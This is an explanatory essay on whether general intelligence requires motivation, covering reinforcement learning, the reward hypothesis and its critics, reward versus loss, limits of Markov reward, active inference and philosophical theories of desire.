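# Reward, desire and curiosity in self-learning systems, and whether general intelligence needs motivation

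## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to more reward over time. The reward signal is only a number, which the learning process receives after an action and uses to make similar actions more or less likely. A program trained this way played backgammon better than the strongest human players, and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe the activity of dopamine neurons in the brain.

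Reward steers a machine's learning roughly as pleasure and pain steer an animal's, so researchers have long used the language of motivation to describe such machines. They talk about what a system wants, or a robot's curiosity about a room it has not entered. Many use these words as shorthand. Others take them more seriously and argue that general intelligence (competence across many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones) is impossible without motivation. Their opponents think a system could understand the world thoroughly without wanting anything.

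The argument for motivation runs as follows:

1. A system that learns from its own activity needs a standard of better and worse. Without one it has no basis for repeating one action and dropping another.
2. That standard plays the part of a desire, because it disposes the system to bring some results about and to avoid others.
3. A system that must choose its own data needs a standard of what is worth learning. To seek out experience by that standard is curiosity.
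4. General intelligence involves learning from one's own activity and choosing one's own data, so general intelligence needs motivation.

The last step assumes that general intelligence has to come from this kind of self-directed learning, and could not come from examples that someone else has picked.

Several terms need definitions before anyone can test the argument's steps. Motivation is whatever starts, directs and sustains a system's activity. This definition is deliberately broad and leaves open whether the system feels anything. Psychologists have proposed many narrower ones, and a few doubt that the concept is useful. Many tie motivation to flexible behaviour. A hungry rat will learn a complicated maze to get food, whereas a fly's feeding follows the stimulus in front of it. A goal also involves flexibility, because it is an outcome that a system steers towards under varied conditions.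 A desire is a state that disposes its holder to bring something about, though theories of desire differ on what else it requires. Curiosity is a tendency to seek experience because it offers something to learn.

### Where the argument came from

In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist who studied how cats escape from boxes, stated the first step as a law. When satisfaction closely follows a response, the animal becomes more likely to make that response in the same situation, and discomfort has the opposite effect. The stronger the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change. Thorndike called this the law of effect. He thought that it and a second law, about sheer repetition, together explained all learning, including imitation and reasoning.

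Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. This brings the standard of better and worse very close to desire, since whatever strengthens a response is also something the animal tends to pursue. He distinguished what satisfies an animal from what is good for it. Overeating and drunkenness, for example, satisfy people well past the point of usefulness, and only observation can establish what satisfies a given creature. In his account, a need does not produce the behaviour that would meet it. The cat in the box does whatever its nature and past training connect with being shut in, and relief strengthens the response that happened to work.

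Clark Hull, another American psychologist, built on the law of effect in the 1940s and gave motivation a larger role. In his drive theory, bodily needs such as hunger create a drive, the drive energises behaviour, and an event reinforces a response by reducing the drive. An animal without drives would therefore have little to make it act, and it would learn nothing from the actions it did take.

In a 1948 report, Alan Turing sketched a learning machine, a "pleasure-pain system", that would choose an action at random wherever it had no settled one and record the choice provisionally. A pain stimulus would cancel the provisional entries, and a pleasure stimulus would make them permanent. In the early 1960s, Donald Michie described a device of this general kind that learned noughts and crosses. It had a matchbox for every position in the game, and each box held beads whose colours stood for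 possible moves. The operator chose the machine's move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes that had been used or removed some, depending on the result. The device is a useful example because it plainly has a standard of better and worse, even though it is made only of matchboxes and beads.

Most researchers then turned to learning from labelled examples. Harry Klopf, a scientist with the United States Air Force, objected in the 1970s that the field had lost sight of the drive to get some result from the environment. His ideas led Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton to begin the work that became modern reinforcement learning. Sutton later proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can think of whatever we mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a number, the reward, that the system receives.

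In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) combine this with a definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." They observe that if Sutton and McCarthy are both right, solving the problem of reinforcement learning is enough to build an artificial intelligence. Solving it may even be necessary, because a system that could achieve everything we mean by goals would at least implicitly be maximising reward. David Silver and colleagues proposed a related hypothesis in 2021, that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward.

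None of this is settled. Bowling and colleagues work out what goals would have to be like for Sutton's claim to hold, without affirming or rejecting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the claim among the dogmas that have shaped the field, along with the habit of treating learning as finding a solution to a task rather than as continuing adaptation. McCarthy's definition mentions goals, but a system that only ever pursues the goals people give it could still satisfy the definition. People also disagree about whether a definition of general intelligence should mention goals at all.

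The physicist Claudius Gros came closest to stating the whole argument, in *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems* (2009). He asks how a highly developed system selects its actions and targets, and calls this the motivational problem. He thinks reasoning cannot solve it, because reasoning only serves targets that the emotions have already set. He describes a pyramid of drives, with survival at the bottom, then emotional drives, then the drives that people acquire from their culture. He treats survival as keeping certain variables, such as blood sugar or a robot's battery charge, within a given range. A creature with only the survival drive could do nothing except improve its odds of staying alive, even when it was in no danger and exploring out of curiosity would serve it better.

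Gros believes that human-level artificial intelligence requires all of these layers. His reasons are mostly biological. Evolution produced human intelligence this way, and he knew of no other way to do it. He acknowledges that one part of his theory, that emotional states generate reward signals, is a working hypothesis without direct clinical support. He complains that most artificial intelligence researchers ignored the problem because they assumed that human supervisors could choose the goals.

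A participant in an online forum raised a more modest version. They imagined an infant-like machine that faces noisy and mostly uninteresting data, and asked whether it would learn to fetch a red ball more effectively if it were penalised for bumping into walls and rewarded for fetching the ball. They then asked whether any learner needs desires or priorities of some sort to narrow its attention enough to learn efficiently. One reply was that a learner with no goals, and nothing else to select what it explores, would just study specks of dust. The original participant had also seen a difficulty with the idea, since nearly every learning algorithm has some measure of error, and it would be silly to attribute pleasure and pain to a formula for dividing up images.

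### How a system learns from reward

Reinforcement learning runs in a loop. The system receives an observation and acts, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. For a cleaning robot, the observation might be a camera image and a battery reading, and the action might be a turn or a move forward. The designer might set the reward at 1 for each piece of rubbish collected and −10 for a flat battery. Nobody tells the robot which route to take. Its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, may be little more than guesswork at first, and learning changes it based on the rewards that follow.

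Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. Thorndike illustrated the trouble with four imaginary boxes, each with a wooden or metal catch, called a button, that the cat must turn to open the door. The door opens after one second in one box and after five, fifty and five hundred seconds in the others. A cat would quickly form the habit of turning the button in the one-second box, he thought, and almost certainly never form it where the wait was five hundred seconds. Reinforcement learning deals with delay by means of value, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a state or an action. The quantity under estimate is the return, the sum of all later rewards, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes distant rewards count for less:

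G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Reward and value can differ. A common teaching example uses a grid of 25 squares on which a system moves at random, with γ = 0.9. The system gets a reward of −1 when it bumps into the edge. One special square gives a reward of 10 and sends the system to a square on the bottom edge, while another gives 5 and sends it somewhere safer. The first special square has a value of 8.8, less than its reward, because the system is likely to bump into the edge afterwards. The second has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its reward.

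A system that does not know these values in advance has to learn them from experience, and the simplest rule for doing so is

V ← V + α(r − V).

Here V is the current estimate, r is the reward just received, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the error, which is the reward minus the estimate. Suppose a robot has a button that always gives a reward of 1, its estimate of the button's value starts at 0, and α = 0.5.

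| Press | V before | Error (r − V) | V after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

Every press halves the remaining gap, so after n presses the estimate is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. If the button breaks after three presses and gives no reward on the fourth, the next error is −0.875 and the estimate drops to 0.4375. A smaller step size makes learning slower and steadier. With α = 0.1, the first three estimates would be 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271. A constant α gives recent rewards more weight than old ones. The textbook section *Temporal Differences* justifies this on the grounds that a learning system's later estimates are more accurate than its earlier ones. But when the rewards vary, the estimate does not converge to their average.

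The button is a special case, since one reward follows the press and then nothing more. In the general rule, which appears in the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, the whole return G takes the place of r. The system then has to wait until it knows the return before it can learn anything. Temporal-difference methods avoid the wait by letting one estimate learn from the next:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

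where s is the state the system has left and s′ the state it has reached. In noughts and crosses, for instance, the value of a position can stand for the chance of winning from it. A won position has a value of 1 and an unfamiliar one starts at 0.5. When a player moves from an unfamiliar position to a won one, a step size of 0.1 raises the earlier position's value from 0.5 to 0.55. Over many games the credit for winning spreads backwards to the moves that prepared the win.

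Values affect behaviour only through the policy. A common policy usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally takes a random one. A system that always repeated the best action it knew would never discover a better one, but constant experimenting would earn it little reward. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and the third step of the argument builds on it. Curiosity would be a more selective way to explore than random trials. Engineers imitate it with an intrinsic reward, which they compute from the system's own learning or surprise rather than its success at an outside task.

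Some systems also learn to predict what each possible action would lead to, and compare the predictions before they act. Engineers call these systems model-based. A model-free system makes no such predictions and relies on values and habits learned from its past actions.

### Reward and loss

The forum participant's worry about error measures points to the distinction between reward and loss, which much of the later dispute depends on. Much machine learning uses a loss rather than a reward. A loss measures how wrong an output is, and training adjusts the system to reduce it.

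In self-supervised learning, a system learns to predict parts of the data from other parts, with no reward for the effects of actions. Developers first train large language models this way. For example, a system learning to predict the next word of a text might be given "the kettle is on the" and assign a probability of 0.1 to the true next word, "stove". A standard loss for this task is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 2.3. Training adjusts the system's internal settings to make "stove" more probable in such a context. If the probability rises to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.69.

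Both numbers measure how well the system did, but they depend on different things. The loss depends on the prediction and the text. The prediction has no effect on the world, so the next sentence in the training data will be the same however badly the system did on this one. A reward depends on what happened after an action, and the action also helps determine what the system observes next. If the cleaning robot never enters the kitchen, it gathers no data about kitchens.

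A loss also gives the learner more information than a reward does. The text contains the right answer, so the loss shows in which direction to change the output. A reward only scores the action the system took. A robot that turned left and received no reward has to try turning right to find out what reward that brings.

In practice, the terms "loss" and "reward" overlap, because engineers often train systems on a loss function that contains rewards. A loss can depend on what an output causes, but it doesn't have to. The argument's first step is worded loosely enough to cover both a loss and a reward signal. The second step fits reward more naturally, since learning a disposition to bring about results seems to require feedback on results.

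### Three readings of "needs motivation"

People who agree that general intelligence needs motivation may have quite different claims in mind.

The weakest claim is that such a system needs some training objective, meaning a reward or a loss that shaped it while it learned. The objective may play no part after training. For example, a program that labels photographs had a training objective, but the finished program returns a label when it is given a picture and otherwise does nothing.

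A stronger claim is that the system needs a goal while it is working. Gros describes a football-playing robot that tracks the position and speed of the ball, runs elaborate calculations, and keeps playing until the match ends or the battery fails. The robot has a goal in the relevant sense because it steers towards an outcome as conditions change, even though its programmers chose the goal and the robot cannot change it. A system can have such a goal without ever having had a training objective, as a thermostat does when it steers a room towards a temperature.

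The strongest claim is that a generally intelligent system needs goals of its own, which persist from one task to the next and lead it to act without a request. This is what Gros means by motivation. His autonomous systems set their own goals and stay active even when nothing is happening around them. He says the football robot is not self-active, because it never considers doing something else.

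A goal can be a system's "own" even if it came from outside. An animal did not choose to feel hunger, and its genes fixed the range in which its blood sugar should stay, but we still call the hunger the animal's own. Bowling and colleagues distinguish rewards that express the learner's preferences from rewards that express the preferences of a designer, who may observe things the learner cannot. Because an outside origin doesn't disqualify a goal, this distinction can't determine which goals are the learner's own. A more workable test is whether the goal keeps directing the system's activity when nobody has set it a task. A stray dog passes this test, but the football robot doesn't, because it has nothing to do once the match is over.

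## Does a self-learning system need a reward signal?

The argument for motivation begins with the claim that any system that learns from its own activity needs a standard of better and worse. Reward is the usual candidate, but a great deal of learning happens without it. A system can learn what kitchens look like, or what tends to follow a flash of lightning, by making predictions and correcting its errors, with accuracy as its standard. The case for reward depends on whether accuracy could also guide what the system does.

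### Learning to predict and learning to act

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) compares two landmark programs of the 2010s, AlexNet and DQN. AlexNet sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. During training, it assigned a probability to each category for a photograph and then received the correct label, which determined how its settings changed. This is supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. DQN learned to play Atari video games at a human level from the pixels on the screen and the game score, which served as its reward.

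AlexNet's answers had no effect on which photograph it was given next, so its training could not have taught it to give a worse answer now to get an easier photograph later. DQN's moves did affect the next screen, and its learning method passed credit for points back to earlier moves. It could therefore learn to make a move because of the situation it led to. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value and bases an account of agency on it.

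A reward signal does not guarantee this sensitivity. Butlin gives the example of a system that learns from reward which of several slot machines pays best. Its choice of machine doesn't change the situation it faces next, so it never has to learn how one action can prepare for another.

A system can still learn about consequences through prediction. One that watched thousands of cooking videos might learn that a pan of oil left on a high flame catches fire, but that knowledge alone would not lead it to take the pan off the heat. Butlin makes a similar point about a chatbot that can predict how a user would respond to each possible remark. The chatbot could use those predictions to choose its remarks only if it could also evaluate the resulting conversations.

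Training every part of a system on reward could also teach it not to notice threats. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies how brains learn, describes a camper called Ned who hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. If a single learning rule adjusted every part of Ned's brain to make such a bad experience less likely, he would become less keen on camping, which is reasonable. But he would also become less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and less likely to recognise a spider when he sees one. Byrnes thinks brains avoid this kind of wishful thinking by keeping much of their processing away from the main reward signal. In his view, low-level perception seems to learn from prediction alone.

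### Predictions that make themselves true

Prediction works well for perception, but Byrnes argues against using it to control muscles. Suppose that a system's predictions about its own movements cause those movements. Whether it predicts that its arm will move or stay still, the arm does what it predicted. The prediction error is zero either way, so it gives the system no basis for choosing between moving the arm and keeping it still. Predictions about a falling ball can be wrong, because whether the ball bounces doesn't depend on the prediction.

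The tie is not always exact. Moving the arm may have less predictable consequences than keeping it still. A system that reduced its errors over a longer period would then tend to stay still, and it would prefer any fixed habit to varied behaviour. So a system can sometimes use prediction error to choose between actions, but it will choose the more predictable one, which may leave a hungry animal unfed. Byrnes's conclusion holds in the slightly weaker form that something other than accuracy has to favour the results that are good for the system.

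Byrnes thinks this something is reward, and that it selects thoughts as well as movements. The arm example doesn't establish this, because a reflex that moved the arm towards any apple within reach would also break the tie. Evolution or an engineer would have made the choice in advance. But a reflex can't improve, so the arm would keep reaching for the apples even if they turned out to be wax.

To improve, the system needs feedback that depends on the results of its actions. Byrnes notes in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* that such feedback is harder to use than a prediction error because it does not include the right answer. Reward is the usual form of this feedback. It is not yet clear whether the feedback has to be a single number that arrives after the action.

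### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver and colleagues hypothesise that intelligence serves the maximisation of a single number, the reward. A squirrel rewarded for keeping its hunger down has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, and bluff other squirrels about the location. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need language to get warning of a mess from conversation, and social skills to encourage young children to make less of one. Silver and colleagues also point to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier work had treated the shape of a position, tactics and the endgame as separate problems, but AlphaGo became good at all of them when it was rewarded only for winning.

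Even if reward is enough, it may not be necessary, since another kind of training might also be enough. Silver and colleagues give reasons to doubt the alternatives. Supervised learning addresses a teacher's goal in the teacher's environment. Unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, supplies no goal for choosing actions, and the world may be too complex to model without goals to focus on. A fixed dataset will always be much smaller than the world. These are good reasons to give a system a goal and contact with the world, but weaker reasons to express that goal as a numerical reward. Lecture slides on *Reward is Enough* suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might have been a better title.

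In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, Roitblat accuses Silver and colleagues of circular reasoning. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure that achievement by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. This is a fair criticism of their definition, but only experiments could establish whether a simple reward in a rich environment would produce language or social skill.

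Roitblat's other objection is that reward selects among actions but doesn't create them. A mouse thrown into a cave will not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. AlphaZero, a later program, learned Go without records of human games, but it began with the rules, a way to represent the board and a method for searching through possible moves, so it could not have stacked the stones in piles. This objection counts against the claim that reward is enough. But the first step of the argument requires only that something select among actions, and Roitblat accepts that reward does that.

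Byrnes finds the claim ambiguous. If evolution counts as a learner whose reward is reproductive success, then reward was obviously enough to produce human intelligence. If Silver and colleagues mean learning within a lifetime, the claim is more interesting, and Byrnes thinks it is false of real brains.

His main example is a bird that has to learn its song. Part of its brain already measures how good the song sounds, so the natural reward would rise with the song's quality. But the bird must divide its time between practising and looking for food, and a bird that sings badly ought to practise more. The natural reward would make practice least rewarding for the birds that needed it most. Rewarding improvement would not solve the problem either, because a slow learner would get little reward from practising even though it should persist.

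The solution is separate signals. The part of the brain that controls the song gets more reward when the song sounds better, while the part that decides how to spend time gets more reward for practising when the song sounds worse. Byrnes cites work by Fee and Goldberg as evidence that bird brains are organised this way. Both signals are rewards, so the bird is a counterexample only to the idea that a single reward is enough. Byrnes expects advanced artificial intelligence to combine reinforcement learning with parts that learn by prediction. If Silver and colleagues would call that combination reinforcement learning, he has little disagreement with them.

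### Can one number express every goal?

Vamplew and colleagues object to a single-number reward on more general grounds in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They show that Silver and colleagues did intend the reward to be a single number, or scalar, that would represent several objectives by weighting and combining them. Silver and colleagues regarded methods that keep the objectives separate as solutions to special cases, but Vamplew and colleagues think the separation matters.

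Weighted combinations are easy to build. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes one for training systems that search for information and answer questions. The reward is the answer's score plus 0.25 times a measure of progress in the search, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 therefore always gets a higher reward than one that scores 0, but the bonus can reverse the order of answers that are closer in quality. An answer that scores 0.6 with a progress score of 1 gets a reward of 0.85, while one that scores 0.8 with a progress score of 0 gets only 0.8. The bonus also gives the system something to learn from when all its attempts get the same answer score. But the researchers set the weight using their own judgement of how much searching matters.

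Some reasonable compromises cannot win under any weighting. Suppose that an animal has a choice of three feeding sites.

| Site | Food | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Open field | 10 | 0 |
| Hedge | 4 | 4 |
| Burrow | 0 | 10 |

If food has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the hedge always scores 4 and either the field or the burrow scores at least 5, so the weighted sum never favors the hedge. Yet a cautious animal might sensibly choose it. A different formula can express this preference with one number. For example, each place could be rated by the lower of its two scores, which is 4 for the hedge and 0 for the others. This formula becomes awkward when food and safety accumulate over many days, because the lower of the two running totals depends on the animal's whole past.

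This is a problem because engineers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent experience. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. In their setup, Alice must design a reward that conveys a task to a learner, Bob. One of their examples has two states with two actions each, and only one unacceptable policy.

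For example, a household robot might alternate between the kitchen and the hall, either sweeping or resting in each room. Alice will accept any policy that sweeps at least one room, and she wants all such policies to earn the same reward. If sweeping both rooms earns the same as sweeping only the kitchen, then sweeping and resting must earn the same in the hall. By the same reasoning, they must earn the same in the kitchen. Resting in both rooms therefore earns as much as any other policy, even though it is the only one Alice wanted to rule out.

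Alice can avoid the problem by allowing the acceptable policies to differ in value. With a reward of 1 for each room swept, sweeping both earns 2, sweeping one earns 1, and sweeping neither earns 0. Abel and colleagues recognise this weaker way of expressing a task. But it doesn't always work. Suppose that Alice wants the rooms to match, so that the robot must sweep both or neither. Let k₁ and k₀ be the rewards for sweeping and resting in the kitchen, and let h₁ and h₀ be the rewards in the hall. Then

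(k₁ + h₁) + (k₀ + h₀) = (k₁ + h₀) + (k₀ + h₁).

The two acceptable policies, on the left, have the same combined reward as the two unacceptable ones, on the right, so the acceptable policies cannot both have a higher reward than both unacceptable ones.

These results have a limited scope. Alice could still get acceptable behaviour by rewarding the robot for sweeping everywhere. But she can't use one Markov reward to convey both that sweeping nowhere would also be acceptable and that sweeping a single room would be worse than either. The problem would disappear if the robot recorded what it did in the previous room and the reward could depend on that record.

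Using several rewards instead of one would also help. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards, kept separate, can pick out any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that always take the same action in the same state. For the matching rooms, one reward could add 1 for sweeping the kitchen and subtract 1 for sweeping the hall, while another did the reverse. A policy would be acceptable if neither total fell below zero over a round of both rooms.

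Bowling and colleagues approach the problem from the other side and ask what goals must be like for reward to express them. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and among gambles that produce different histories with given probabilities. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

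- Completeness: for any two options, the goal prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

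Preferences that meet these conditions correspond to a utility, a number for each history whose average ranks the gambles. The reward for a step could simply be the change in utility that the step brings, but calculating it might require a memory of everything that had happened so far. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition. Placing the same experience before two histories must multiply the difference in value between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that experience. The utility then has the form

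u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t is one step and h is the history that follows it. They prove that preferences have this form if and only if they meet all five conditions.

The matching rooms break the fifth condition. Sweeping the hall is better than resting there if the robot has just swept the kitchen, and worse if it has just rested. A factor between 0 and 1 can shrink a preference but can't reverse it. Other goals may break the first condition. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues point out that reward can't encode goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts. For example, someone might regard neither justice nor mercy as the better virtue without regarding them as equally good. A single reward can't represent that view, because it has to rank one above the other or treat them as equal. Yet that person could still learn from experience to act more justly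 or more mercifully.

### Imitation and instructions

A system can learn by imitation without a reward signal. It uses recordings of an expert's situations and actions to learn to predict what the expert would do. Microsoft reports that its agents can mimic complex human play in video games from as few as 10 demonstrations.

In *Learning to play*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2025) wanted far more data than recordings of players' actions could supply. They first collected human play from many three-dimensional games, with the players' actions and some written instructions, and used it to train a model to infer players' actions from video alone. They then used the model to fill in the missing actions in a much larger collection of public videos, and trained an agent that takes text as part of its input.

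In supervised learning, the standard of better and worse is in the choice of data. Butlin imagines using supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner's behaviour exactly. The copy makes the same clever preparatory moves, but its own training never used information about what those moves achieved. Their usefulness explains the copy's behaviour only because it explains how the training data came about. People can also apply a standard when they select the recordings. If engineers keep only the games that were won, their selection serves the same function as a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing.

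So imitation can produce competent action without reward. But it is less clearly an exception to the argument's first step, which concerns systems that learn from their own activity, because an imitator learns from someone else's. If a mistake puts it in a situation that no expert faced, the recordings may contain nothing to copy. It can try something new, but it needs some further standard to learn whether the attempt worked. Imitation is a stronger objection to the argument's last step, which assumes that other people's examples are not enough.

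People can also state a goal in words, but an instruction such as "go through the red door" is useless to a system that cannot connect it with an outcome. The system can learn this connection from demonstrations if the training data pair instructions with what players did. If it must learn from its own attempts, something has to check whether it went through the door. The result of that check works as a reward, even if it isn't called one.

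A model-based system may not need trial and error. It can learn from data to predict the results of actions, then choose the action whose predicted result best fits a goal description it is given. No reward has to shape it beforehand, because it judges actions by comparing their predicted results with the goal when it chooses.

### Preferences as expectations

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed, tries to explain perception and action through prediction alone. In this theory, a brain can reduce a mismatch between its predictions and its sensations either by revising the predictions, which is perception, or by acting to change the sensations. Vance's *Action Prevents Error* describes the proposed mechanism for action. The brain predicts the bodily sensations that a movement would produce. Because the movement hasn't happened yet,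 the prediction is wrong, and reflexes move the body until the error disappears.

The theory therefore gives self-fulfilling predictions a central role in action. *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations* (Wiese, 2017) examines a strange consequence of this. To start moving an arm, the brain has to represent the arm as already moving, which is false, and adjust the sensory signals that would otherwise correct the mistake. Vance thinks the standard account faces several problems and proposes that action prevents errors instead of removing them after they arise.

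On either account, something must still determine which movement the brain predicts. In active inference, preferences do this, and they are encoded as probabilities. An animal's brain assigns a high probability to being warm and fed, and the animal acts to make those predictions true. A common measure of surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability of an observation. If the probability of warmth is 0.9 and that of cold is 0.1, warmth has a surprise of about 0.11 and cold has a surprise of about 2.30. Minimising average surprise leads to the same choices as maximising a reward of ln p. Conversely, any rewards r for a finite set of observations can be converted into such probabilities by making p proportional to eʳ. The full theory also favours actions that provide information, which this calculation leaves out.

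The system's preferences are therefore set by expectations instead of a reward. These expectations have to resist ordinary learning. If a cold animal revised them as it revises its other predictions, it would learn to expect cold over a long winter and stop looking for warmth.

Critics of the theory raise the dark-room problem. If brains minimise surprise, animals ought to find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unpredictable would happen to them. Defenders reply that evolution has given animals expectations of food, and perhaps of play and novelty, so growing hungry in the dark would be very surprising relative to those expectations. In *Surfing Uncertainty*, Clark (2016) addresses the problem as part of a wider defence of the predictive view, and also considers how a brain might do without cost functions, which are numerical measures of how bad an outcome is.

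The reply explains why animals leave the room, but only by using these expectations in place of desires. *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015) leaves open whether desires are a kind of prediction or whether the theory needs a separate notion of value. Byrnes objects that people can want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want. A prisoner may long for release while expecting to serve the whole sentence. A defender of the theory can reply that the prisoner also has a deeper expectation of freedom that guides action, but that expectation is hard to distinguish from a desire.

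Byrnes also thinks that the theory's language obscures simple mechanisms. He imagines a lizard that learns to seek warm places when it is cold and cool places when it is hot. An engineer could describe this with a reward that rises with the outside temperature when the lizard is cold and falls with it when the lizard is hot. In active inference, the lizard predicts a constant body temperature and acts to make the prediction true. Byrnes sees no benefit in the active inference description, and he thinks it encourages people to confuse learning to predict with learning to act, which need at least partly different algorithms.

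*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) cites an experiment in the theory's defence. Researchers grew human or rodent neurons on an array of electrodes and connected them to a simulation of the video game Pong. Guided by active inference, they gave the neurons predictable stimulation after a hit and unpredictable stimulation after a miss, and they reported apparent learning within five minutes of play. If the result holds up, neurons can learn from feedback that looks nothing like food or a score. But hits and misses made no difference to the neurons until the researchers chose which of them would bring the unpredictable stimulation.

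## Does learning from reward give a system desires?

According to the second step of the argument for motivation, a learner's standard of better and worse functions as a desire. The reward signal itself is a poor candidate, because it arrives only after the action. The policy and values that the learner acquires from reward are better candidates, as is whatever makes some results rewarding. Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, so whether a machine has desires may depend on the theory.

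Five cases make the theories easier to compare:

- A thermostat turns on a heater whenever the room falls below 20 degrees.
- A table learner is a model-free system that presses a lever for food pellets. It stores one number, the value, for each action in each situation, and it usually takes the action with the highest number.
- A planner is a model-based system that works the same lever. It also learns how rewarding each result is.
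- AlphaZero, the Go program, played against itself until it could estimate its chances of winning from a position. It uses these estimates as it searches through possible moves.
- A person wants a cup of tea.

### Desire as a disposition to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that desires are dispositions to act. In its simplest version, desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that bring it about. All five cases meet this standard, including the thermostat. But the standard also implies that a woman with a stutter desires to stutter, because she is disposed to, even though she may badly want not to.

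Philosophers usually deal with the stutter example by adding beliefs to the definition. To desire something is then to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. A person who wants tea will put the kettle on, or go to a café if the kettle is broken. The thermostat has only one response, and would keep sending the same signal even if someone had disconnected the heater.

The table learner also falls short. Its number for pressing the lever summarizes past rewards but doesn't record that they came with pellets. If someone put a dish of pellets next to the lever, the table learner would have no reason to prefer the dish until it happened to visit the dish and got a reward. The planner does record that pressing leads to pellets. If it also knew that a drawer contained pellets, it could open the drawer when the lever jammed.

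Adding beliefs to the definition of desire doesn't remove every counterexample. The philosopher Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double fault, and becomes so nervous that he serves that way. His belief leads to the action, but he has no desire to double fault. One reply is that a desire must have the function of producing the action, and beliefs about double faults don't have the function of producing double faults.

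Warren Quinn imagined a man, Radioman, who turns on every radio he finds, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, takes this case as a reason to look for desire in the causes of action instead of the disposition to act. A trained machine may resemble Radioman in that it may repeatedly bring about the same result without giving any other sign that the result matters to it.

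Some philosophers instead hold that wanting something means believing it is good or having it appear good. Rats are a problem for this view because they seem to want to escape from cats without having any idea of goodness. T. M. Scanlon holds that a person desires something when the thought of it keeps coming back in a favourable light and draws their attention to reasons for it. None of the four machines has a train of thought that could keep returning to pellets or winning.

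### Desire as a useful description

Daniel Dennett proposed that we can treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung uses it to define a minimal form of goal-directedness. A system is minimally goal-directed if it seeks certain states in many situations and maintains them when something disturbs it, so that describing those states as its goals helps people predict, understand or control it. The description does not have to match any particular state inside the system.

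Dung counts all living things as goal-directed in this sense, including bacteria, which reliably avoid harmful substances. A chess program also qualifies, because an opponent can sometimes predict its moves by supposing that it is trying to capture the queen. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because supposing that it wants to get its sums right doesn't help anyone predict more than they could from knowing that it does sums.

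By this standard, the table learner has a goal even though it keeps no record of pellets. But the standard can't distinguish between systems that behave alike for different reasons. Radioman meets it because attributing to him a desire for radios to be on predicts his behaviour very well. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* instead treats desires as real parts of the mechanism that chooses between options, and counts everything from wanting to get out of debt to liking a song as a desire. A stored number that makes the table learner press the lever would arguably be a very simple desire in this sense.

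Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, doubt that behaviour alone can establish whether a system has a goal. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue that anyone who measures it must first make four choices, which together form a reference frame:

- where the system ends and its surroundings begin
- which variables to consider when looking for the cause of its actions
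- what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

Judged only by its behaviour, a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Similarly, if every action earns a reward of zero, all policies earn the same total, so any behaviour is optimal. An observer inferring a reward from behaviour therefore needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to choose between a reward of zero and a more interesting one.

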